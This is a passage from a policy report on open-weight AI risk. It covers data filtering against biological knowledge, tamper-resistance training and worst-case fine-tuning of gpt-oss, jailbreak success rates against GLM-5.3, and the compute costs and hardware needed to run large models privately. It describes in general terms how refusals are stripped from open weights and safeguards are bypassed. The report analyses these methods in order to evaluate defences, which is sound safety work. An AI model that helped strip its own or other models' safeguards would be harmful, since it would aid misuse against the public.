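Two of Commey's choices probably make the comparison too favourable to open release for the most dangerous models. Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove safeguards but casual users often won't, which may stop being true if someone publishes a copy with the safeguards removed. Commey also sets the permanent loss from publishing weights with safeguards at no more than 0.65 units in the main ranges, about the same as the loss from a year of casual misuse in the baseline without safeguards. The expected loss could be many times larger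 for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. The comparison is more useful for models whose main danger is ordinary cybercrime.

### What a real decision would need

Commey lists six things that nobody has measured well enough to settle a real case:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route, including theft
- how long different defenders take to get one that they can afford and legally use
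- how long defenders take to turn access into protection that works and that people have installed
- how many attackers could act only because of a public release, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defensive work broader access produces, and whether a given capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into protection
- how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems

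Some of this can be measured. Anthropic has to track when it reports each flaw to enforce its disclosure deadlines, and software companies can often tell how many users have installed an update. Combining those records would give a measured value for μ, at least for some products. Providers could count the security requests they wrongly refuse and publish the totals.

How long attackers wait for a model is much harder to measure, because they don't announce when they get one. Investigators could look for signs of particular models in real attacks and compare the attack dates with the models' release dates. Intelligence agencies may know more about model theft, but they rarely publish what they know. Until better evidence exists, a developer that withholds a model to gain time could at least say which attackers it expects to delay, by how long, and which defences should be in place by then.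 Commey suggests reviewing the decision whenever a new foreign model appears, the cost of running models falls sharply, or defenders miss their deadlines.

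## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

Developers usually withhold a model's weights because of a few dangerous abilities. If they could permanently leave those abilities out, they could release the weights, and it would matter much less how long withholding delays an attacker. Hedlin's plan for American open models at the frontier depends on developers being able to do this. Researchers have had some success keeping biological knowledge out of small models, but hacking skill looks much harder to leave out.

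### What disappears when a developer publishes the weights

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | The provider's servers | They don't reach anyone running a private copy |
| Filters on requests and answers | A separate program alongside the model | Users can switch the filter off, even if the developer publishes it with the model |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Every copy starts with them, but users can remove them |
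| Missing knowledge | The weights | Every copy lacks it until someone teaches the model or supplies the facts |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer. It leaves out ordinary filters because anyone with the weights can easily disable them.

Safeguards on hosted models fail too. According to The Next Web, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company that hosts its model can fix a jailbreak for every user at once.

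People who hold a model's weights can remove its refusals, often without making it less capable. Refusal training mostly changes how the model responds to requests, so the underlying knowledge remains. Removing refusals would not expose dangerous material that the model never learned.

### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it processes an enormous collection of text. Developers can search that collection for dangerous material and remove it before they start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology related to weapons:

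1. They used an existing AI model to extract a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. More than 90 percent contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, assessed documents that the search had flagged and rejected those that seemed to contain the unwanted material.
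4. The researchers trained new models from scratch on the remaining text, and compared them with an identical model trained on all of it.

The word search takes little computing and leaves only a small share of the documents for the classifier to process. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

In their strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, they used the classifier on the text for the final stage of training. It cleared about 47 percent of the flagged documents, so a word list alone evidently discards a lot of harmless science.

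### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on that test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format, in which a model has to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format. In the ordinary format they scored below the unfiltered model, but their answers still showed some knowledge of the subject.

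O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But their general-knowledge test excluded biology, and their separate biology test covered only school and college material. They left out virology because it overlaps heavily with the material they filtered out. A filtered model would probably be worse at helping a vaccine researcher, and these tests don't measure how much worse.

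The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After about 10,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), the models still had far less of it than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Many people adapt open models for innocent reasons, and doing so can accidentally undo other kinds of safeguard, but further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't bring the filtered knowledge back.

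This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive release, but the attack tested was fairly small. It used about 0.06 percent as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which might cost about $100 to rent for that long. A state or a well-funded group could spend thousands of times as much.

The models were also small, and the researchers hadn't tried to make them competitive even with others of their size. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. A filter that misses one document in a hundred might be good enough for a small model but not for one that can learn a fact from a single mention. Larger models might also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones that any sensible filter would keep.

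### Supplying the missing facts

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary.

They reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is true of a question whose answer is in the paper's summary. It is less convincing for a long project, where a model might explain the paper, combine it with others and work out why an experiment failed. But someone who doesn't know the subject often searches for the wrong things, and a filtered model may do the same. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. If filtering does leave models dependent on outside sources, controls on new pathogen data become more useful.

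O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. It stopped the models from using the supplied summaries, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the facts.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents were close enough to real biology to help the models guess.

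A hosted model's ability to use supplied facts can be an advantage, because the provider could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for vetted users. An impostor who got past the checks would still gain access, but an ordinary user who jailbroke the model would learn much less.

### Other attempts at filtering

Several other groups have tried filtering, and their results make it less likely that the findings of *Deep Ignorance* were a fluke. A team led by Lee used a related method around the same time, but only on models of up to 500 million weights and against up to 500 steps of retraining. Casper and colleagues cite a group led by Chen, which also greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and a group led by Liu, whose models also withstood thousands of steps of retraining.

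OpenAI had less success with its open model gpt-oss. The company filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company hadn't cut in this way. The two did about equally well on biology.

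Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of filtering, but it is weak evidence about how well a thorough filter would work. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of those documents can still learn most of the facts. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed every document they flagged.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole areas of science or engineering. It has done worse on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* study, so the group is not neutral about the method, but it reports its failures as well as its successes.

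### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering training data requires a developer to plan ahead and train a model from scratch. A developer with a finished model would prefer to erase dangerous knowledge from it or make its refusals harder to remove. Researchers have tried many methods. Some methods delete parts of the network, while others simulate an attacker during training and adjust the model until the simulated attack fails.

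The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers attack the methods, the best ones withstand only several hundred training steps. Methods that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or its fluency.

Inventors' tests of their own defences are too optimistic, partly because a defence trained against one kind of attack can fail against another, and attackers can choose among many. The same caution applies to *Deep Ignorance*, because its results come from tests by the people who built the models. They published the models, so others can try to break them.

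The number of training steps is also a poor measure of how hard a safeguard is to remove. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting good training text could be a bigger obstacle than the computing, but nobody knows how much bigger. Someone with enough data and training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to increase the amount required.

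Some developers may instead publish part of a model and keep the rest on their servers. Users would have to connect to those servers each time they ran the model, which would slow it down but let the developer monitor its use. Attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small. Developers could also publish an encrypted model that runs only with their help, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier model. Casper and colleagues suggest using these arrangements as temporary stages before full release, while the developer can still change its mind.

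### Worst-case testing and gpt-oss

A developer that expects users to alter its model can alter it first and see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build an equivalent model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

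For biology, they compared it with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss narrowly beat o3 on one and scored lower on the other three. It generally scored highest among the open models, though often by a small margin, and was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1.

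OpenAI further trained gpt-oss on 264 practice hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level ones rose only slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks it never succeeded without hints, and neither did o3. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. Someone could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but on a live network they would probably set off alarms.

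OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

This was a much better test than counting how often the original model refuses. Wallace and colleagues also made it stricter by giving gpt-oss extra training that they didn't give its open competitors, which exaggerated how much it would add to what those models could already do. But they used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Anyone can now try larger datasets, better tools and the missing documents on the same weights, with the methods and data of 2026.

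The comparison with DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 has also become dated, so a company that wants to make the same argument has to repeat the work for each release. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported this kind of retraining test before release.

### What Z.ai released in 2026

GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests, which covered hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web. SaferAI put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. Z.ai had published no safety framework for it.

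The American testers at CAISI called its safeguards and security "mixed". The model helped develop exploits. It blocked some sensitive biology questions, but fewer than American models did. This seems to conflict with SaferAI's result. The most likely explanation is that CAISI asked some more obviously dangerous questions. CAISI also found that people running their own copy could get around the safeguards.

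Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

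Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits when open models look unsafe. Their comparison also partly reflects a difference in access, since Anthropic can run extra filters on its own servers. Still, a failure rate of at least 64 percent is high for safeguards that Z.ai had just spent two weeks improving.

### Whom removable safeguards still stop

Many people who might misuse a model won't try very hard. A teenager who wants to break into a classmate's account may give up after a few refusals. Removing the refusals takes some technical skill and a computer powerful enough to handle the model.

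Once one skilled person removes a model's safeguards and shares the result, casual users only have to find a copy, which is much easier than making one. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models already exist in versions altered to disable their safeguards. This kind of sharing can cause serious harm, as altered open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

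Hosting sites could help by removing altered copies, but these are hard to identify among so many models. Researchers are working on ways to trace a model's ancestry from its weights, which might let a site recognise models related to one it has already banned.

Refusals also protect people who use an open model through someone else's service. Those users can't alter the weights, and the host can add its own filters. Z.ai can protect its hosted version of GLM-5.2 this way, even if people alter their private copies.

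A removable safeguard is still worth including because it probably prevents a fair amount of fraud and petty hacking, where the harm comes from many people each doing a little. It offers much less protection against a pandemic, which one determined person with an altered copy of the model might be able to start.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Filtering is most useful when the dangerous knowledge is fairly separate from what ordinary users need. A model can write software, summarise contracts and teach school biology without knowing how laboratories alter viruses. Virologists would find a filtered model less useful, but they are a small group and could instead be given vetted access to a hosted model.

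The knowledge needed for hacking can't be separated from the knowledge needed to write secure software, as Mythos Preview's development showed. A programmer who repairs a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, so removing every document about security flaws from the training data would produce a model that wrote less secure software. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the open questions in research on filtering.

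The gpt-oss tests also suggest that much of hacking ability is general competence rather than specialised knowledge. Most of the model's failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches too soon. A developer who fixed those weaknesses to build a better programming assistant would also make the model better at hacking.

A model can also gain hacking skill after pretraining. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's improvements entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. Filtering the pretraining text would probably not have prevented this, because a model can learn by attempting practice tasks and finding out which attempts succeed. OpenAI gained little from this kind of training with gpt-oss in 2025, but Z.ai started with a stronger model a year later.

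Developers could instead train models against hacking, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests after Moonshot tried this.

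## What wider access to computing power changes

Once a model's weights are public and someone has removed its safeguards, hardware is the main remaining limit on who can use it. Many governments are now paying for computing power so that their researchers and companies can work with advanced AI. Whether this funding makes misuse more likely depends on what people can do with the chips they get.

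### Running, adapting and training a model

An attacker with enough memory to hold a published model's weights can use everything the model can already do, and extra chips allow more attempts. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. If every attempt has a one-in-ten chance, someone with enough chips for 30 attempts has a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^30).

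Adapting a model means training it further on new examples. According to Ansari, this typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training. A health ministry might adapt a model to teach it a local language, and an attacker might do so to remove its refusals or improve a dangerous skill.

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which is now more than two years old. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 calculations a second on this kind of work, so the run would take about 26 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $53 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Adapting the model with 1 percent as much computing would cost about $530,000, and many adaptations, such as O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore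 a small model's missing biology knowledge, are much cheaper.

Most misuse requires only running a model or adapting it slightly. The benefits that poorer countries want often require more than that because, as Gomes argues, running a foreign model cheaply doesn't enable a country to train or adapt one. Computing power for adaptation and training therefore probably helps those countries more than it helps ordinary criminals. But a hostile state could use a large cluster to train a dangerous model of its own.

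### What Kimi K3 needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them at about half a byte each. The memory needed is therefore:

2.8 × 10^12 weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A model that takes up 1,400 gigabytes of memory needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each (1,400/80 = 17.5).

Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, downloaded Kimi K3's files and found that they came to 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to about 20 chips (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). The chips also need spare memory for the text they are processing, and the software has to divide the model evenly between them. With 80-gigabyte chips, 32 is the only number that meets both conditions. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, at $64 an hour, and it was answering questions eleven minutes after the software started.

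Newer chips have more memory, so a model can run on fewer of them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. Moonshot's own recommendation of at least 64 chips is evidently more than the model needs just to run.

At $64 an hour for 32 H100 chips, a criminal group could run Kimi K3 for a day for about $1,500. But a single user would leave most of the chips' capacity unused. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* calculates that a busy server handles a million tokens for about $0.10. One person renting the 32 H100s alone and getting 50 tokens a second would pay about $356 for the same number. Most people will therefore use Kimi K3 through a company that hosts it for many customers and can monitor its use, although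 someone with a strong reason to hide can pay to run it privately.

### Compression and smaller models

Developers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely. Resilience's *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* gives the example of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model needs about 56 gigabytes at full precision but fits in a 17-gigabyte file after compression, small enough for a consumer laptop. Kimi K3 cannot be shrunk nearly as much because Moonshot already publishes it in compressed form.

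| Model | Size of the weights | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, compressed | 17 gigabytes | A good laptop |
| gpt-oss, larger version | Under 80 gigabytes | One data-centre chip, at about $2 an hour |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 32 H100s, 16 B200s or 8 B300s |

Many individuals can run a small model on their own, and almost anyone with a payment card can rent enough hardware for gpt-oss. Running Kimi K3 privately takes a few thousand dollars and some engineering skill, which universities, companies, governments and organised criminals can all manage. A small clinic probably can't, so it will rely on a hosted version of Kimi K3 or use a smaller model.

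Smaller models are also getting better. Resilience reports that the compressed Qwen model scored 51 on an index of tasks that models carry out on their own, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world had been 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science in July 2025, close to the 75 percent OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December.

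These comparisons probably make small models look too good. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the real gap may be somewhat longer. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a single gaming chip will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. That would matter more for misuse, because GLM-5.2, which currently needs data-centre hardware, already does about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks.

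### Public computing programmes

Several governments give researchers and companies free or subsidised computing. Their main programmes had announced the following capacity by the end of 2025:

| Programme | Capacity | Who can use it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot (United States) | Time on government supercomputers and systems donated by companies | Researchers and teachers based in the United States | A project proposal; a separate part of the programme handles sensitive data |
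| AI Factories (EU) | 19 centres built around shared supercomputers; up to five planned "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each | European researchers, start-ups and other companies | An application; free for many smaller users |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | 5,448 chips in its largest machine, Isambard-AI; a planned twentyfold expansion by 2030 | British researchers and smaller companies | A project application |
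| IndiaAI Mission (India) | More than 38,000 chips, spread across private providers | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | An approved application; subsidised prices, on average below $1 per chip-hour |

None of the existing machines would easily train a frontier model. Isambard-AI's chips are about as fast as H100s, so repeating Meta's Llama 3.1 training run would take the whole machine around 200 days. An ordinary research project gets a small fraction of that computing time, which is enough to adapt a model but not to build a leading one. India has more chips, but they are in separate data centres, which makes them hard to use together for one training run.

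The EU's gigafactories would be large enough to train models with dangerous capabilities. With 100,000 chips as fast as those used in the Llama training run, a site could repeat that run in about 11 days. Its operator would need rules for testing models and protecting their weights, as well as checks on who applies to use the site.

For now, public research computing probably adds very little to misuse. To use it, an attacker would have to give a name, describe a project and wait for approval, while a commercial provider would rent out the same chips within minutes. But a scientist with a small grant may have no other affordable way to adapt a model.

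### American exports and the Gulf

The United States also promotes the sale of computing power abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete American AI systems, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Companies apply in groups, and their packages must include security measures. The usual export controls remain in force.

The programme is meant to spread American models along with American hardware, but the hardware can also run models from other countries. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that more chips abroad currently favour Chinese models, because many companies and governments prefer open weights and most of the best open models are Chinese. Many Western companies already run those models on American chips. A country that buys a data centre under the programme could do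 the same, and its models would then have only the safeguards that the Chinese developer and the local operator provided.

The largest overseas projects are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. OpenAI and its partners planned to use one gigawatt of it, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, with security and reporting requirements.

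If eight such chips can hold Kimi K3, 35,000 could run more than 4,000 copies at once, or train large models. These companies rent chips to outside customers, and American officials depend on them to check who those customers are. If the companies break the conditions, officials can refuse to approve further sales, but the chips the companies already have would stay where they are.

### Controls on chips

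Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend limits to most of the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the plan sorted countries into three tiers, with China in the lowest, and was also meant to stop people from getting round the limits by using cloud services or stealing model weights. The Trump administration abandoned the plan that May.

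In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip. Officials used to presume they would refuse licences for China, but now they consider each application separately. Sellers have to show that the exports won't cause shortages for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. Sales to China can't exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and Chinese buyers have to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. That month, Congress was considering tighter limits on foreigners' remote access to chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that the two developments sent mixed signals about what the United States wants.

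Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold Kimi K3. A rule meant to control thousands of chips will rarely stop a group that needs 16. Chip controls matter much more for training, where a shortage can slow down a whole company.

Controls on advanced AI chips have gaps. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, found that China lawfully buys large numbers of these chips and gets around the controls by renting others through the cloud. American Action Forum, a think tank, points out that American rules have begun to address renting. The regulation of 19 November 2026 was mainly about remote access to chips.

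Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that companies such as DeepSeek have adapted by making their models more efficient. An article in Just Security similarly concludes that controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI. That time is useful if defenders have a way to use it, but a strategy that relies on slowing Chinese developers offers little protection once they publish a model.

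### Customer checks and reports of large training runs

A company that rents out chips can count them, charge for them and switch them off. It can also check its customers and probably spot large training runs. A company that sells chips loses most of this control on delivery, because the buyer can move them, resell them or let someone else use them.

Few governments have turned these advantages into binding requirements. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, but the proposal never took effect. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 calculations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In the EU, developers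 must notify the European Commission when a model passes the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations.

Reporting rules like these are easiest to enforce against large developers. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as "a governance of training" that misses two things people can do with existing models. They can get more out of a model by running it many times or letting it reason for longer, sometimes using as much computing as a small training run. They can also run compressed models at home. The paper suggests keeping thresholds to identify models that need a closer look, and adding controls on how people use models after training.

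The lower threshold for biology made sense because some specialised models need very little compute. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about 10^20 calculations, a tiny fraction of the EU's threshold. A similar tool could help someone design weapons and never come to a regulator's attention.

### The argument for shared compute

Supporters of shared compute see it as a safer way to widen the benefits of AI than selling chips to everyone who wants them. The operator of a shared data centre knows who its users are and how much computing power they use, has a record of any attacker's use, and can cut off anyone who misuses the service. A university still gets nearly everything it would get from owning the chips.

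The usefulness of that record depends on what the operator logs. Providers usually can't see a customer's code or data, so a hacking campaign may look like any other job that uses 32 chips for a week. Checks also have to be consistent across providers, because an attacker turned away by a strict company will look for a less careful one. But paying for chips leaves a trail that investigators can follow, which downloading a file to a laptop often doesn't. Hyperstack's instructions for running Kimi K3, for example, begin with opening an account and entering billing details.

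Closer monitoring would also remove some of the appeal of open weights. A ministry that runs its own model to keep its data private won't want a foreign cloud company recording its work. A national or regional data centre is a reasonable compromise, because local law would govern the records. Citizens would still have to trust their own government with those records, which is harder in some countries than in others.

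### Falling costs

Shared compute is a useful control only while people need it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why that need tends to fade. They describe the performance someone can get from a training budget as:

performance = A(H(budget))

A given budget buys more calculations as chips get cheaper, and the same number of calculations produces better performance as researchers find better training methods. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

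Pilz and colleagues distinguish two results of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it, while the performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the richest developers move ahead. A dangerous capability would therefore usually appear first at a company with a very large budget, then at smaller companies, and eventually among individuals. By then the richest developers would have better models, which they could use for defence.

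That lead doesn't always protect people. If performance reaches a ceiling, others catch up. In some fields, even a stronger model may not help the defender enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein model that can't find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model.

The paper's main analysis also assumes that people can use only models they train themselves, though the paper acknowledges that publishing a model's weights immediately removes this barrier. The cost of running an open model therefore matters more than the cost of training it.

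### What newer cost data show

Training costs have continued to fall, at least for large developers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, better methods alone would cut the cost of the $53 million Llama run to about $2.7 million in three years. The estimated halving time is very uncertain (4.5 to 14.3 months), so the cost after three years could range from about $200,000 to $9 million.

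People with small budgets may gain much less. The same work cites an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training, leaving a factor of about 2.6 that was independent of scale. If that is right, the access effect has been weak for individuals who train their own models from scratch, and individuals have gained access mostly because large developers published weights.

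The cost of running models has fallen quickly for everyone. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Lee's Firefox exploits cost roughly $1,000 each in October 2026. At the same rate of decline, they would cost between $10 and $40 two years later. Open-market prices have fallen similarly. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026.

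Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because these models are larger and reason for longer. This fits Pilz and colleagues' performance effect. The strongest capabilities stay with people who can pay for a lot of compute, while the previous year's become cheap.

### How long hardware remains a barrier

Someone who wants to run a model as large as Kimi K3 currently has to buy a lot of equipment or rent it from a company. Governments could therefore require every provider that rents out more than a few chips to run the same customer checks. The checks would probably stop some casual attackers and help investigators find others.

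The opportunity is temporary. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, models that run on a gaming computer match the frontier's general abilities within about a year, and export rules don't cover those computers. *Small models, big threats* (2026) notes that ordinary MacBooks face no restrictions and can run many advanced models. A year may be long enough to fix many software flaws, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

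Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling other things an attacker needs, which matters most in biology. Someone with a capable model on a laptop still has to get DNA and laboratory equipment, and the companies that sell these can check their customers no matter how cheap computing becomes.

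## Which parts of laboratory oversight could work for AI

Companies that sell DNA and laboratory equipment can check their customers because they hand over something physical. Oversight of high-containment laboratories has the same advantage, since an inspector can find the building, count the vials and, if necessary, close the laboratory. Some of these rules could work for AI, but mostly while a model stays on its developer's servers.

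### Comparing the two cases

| Feature | BSL-4 laboratory | Data centre or hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One building | Known sites under one company's control | Anywhere someone keeps a copy |
| Materials | Scarce pathogens and specialised equipment | Large numbers of advanced chips | Free files, and anything from a laptop to a few dozen rented chips |
| Hands-on skill | A great deal, much of it learned by practice | Little for users | Some engineering, which one person can do for many others |
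| Main danger | Accidents; theft and misuse are rarer | Misuse by customers, theft of the weights, and models that get out of a test | Deliberate misuse |
| Inspection | Inspectors can visit, count stocks and interview staff | Regulators can test the model and ask for records | Anyone can test the model, but nobody can monitor all its users |
| Closure | A regulator can stop the work and secure the pathogens | The company can switch the model off within hours | Impossible |

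Like a laboratory, a data centre or hosted model has an owner and a known location, and it depends on equipment that few people have. A government can also order it to stop, as the Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The biggest difference is that a laboratory might admit a few dozen people, while a popular hosted model has hundreds of millions of users, too many for officials to interview.

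Published weights are more like a published genetic sequence, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Closing the laboratory that produced a sequence doesn't remove it from other people's computers. Scientists have made infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, which shows how much someone can do with a sequence and the right equipment.

But someone who has a virus's sequence still has to make the virus in a laboratory, and few novices completed similar tasks in Active Site's trial. A model that helps with biology doesn't remove the need for that work, whereas a model that is good at hacking can carry out an attack with only a computer and a network connection. Comparing published weights to a sequence therefore makes the weights look safer than they are for cyberattacks.

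Accidents and deliberate misuse also call for different rules. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have concentrated on people who would use AI to make weapons and neglected accidents, which are more frequent but usually do less harm. AI may bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories working partly outside the usual safety systems. Protective suits and filtered air help with accidents but do little to stop a trained employee from stealing a vial. For deliberate misuse of AI, the more useful model is an American programme that controls who may have dangerous pathogens.

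### The Federal Select Agent Program

In 1995 an American microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria after lying about why he wanted them. A court convicted him of fraud, and the next year Congress told health officials to regulate transfers of dangerous agents. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses such agents. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run, now covers 63 agents and toxins, including anthrax, smallpox, foot-and-mouth disease and ricin.

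An institution that wants to work with one of them has to go through several steps:

1. It registers, listing the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. It also names an official responsible for following the rules.
2. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate. They return at least every three years to decide on renewal, and at least once in between, often without warning.
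3. The FBI checks each person's records for legal grounds to refuse access. The approval lasts three years.
4. The institution gets permission before transferring an agent or doing certain experiments, such as making a listed agent resistant to a drug that doctors rely on.
5. It immediately reports any theft, loss or release.

Institutions that break the rules can lose their registration and face fines or criminal charges. If the programme suspends or revokes a registration, the institution must immediately stop all work with the agents concerned.

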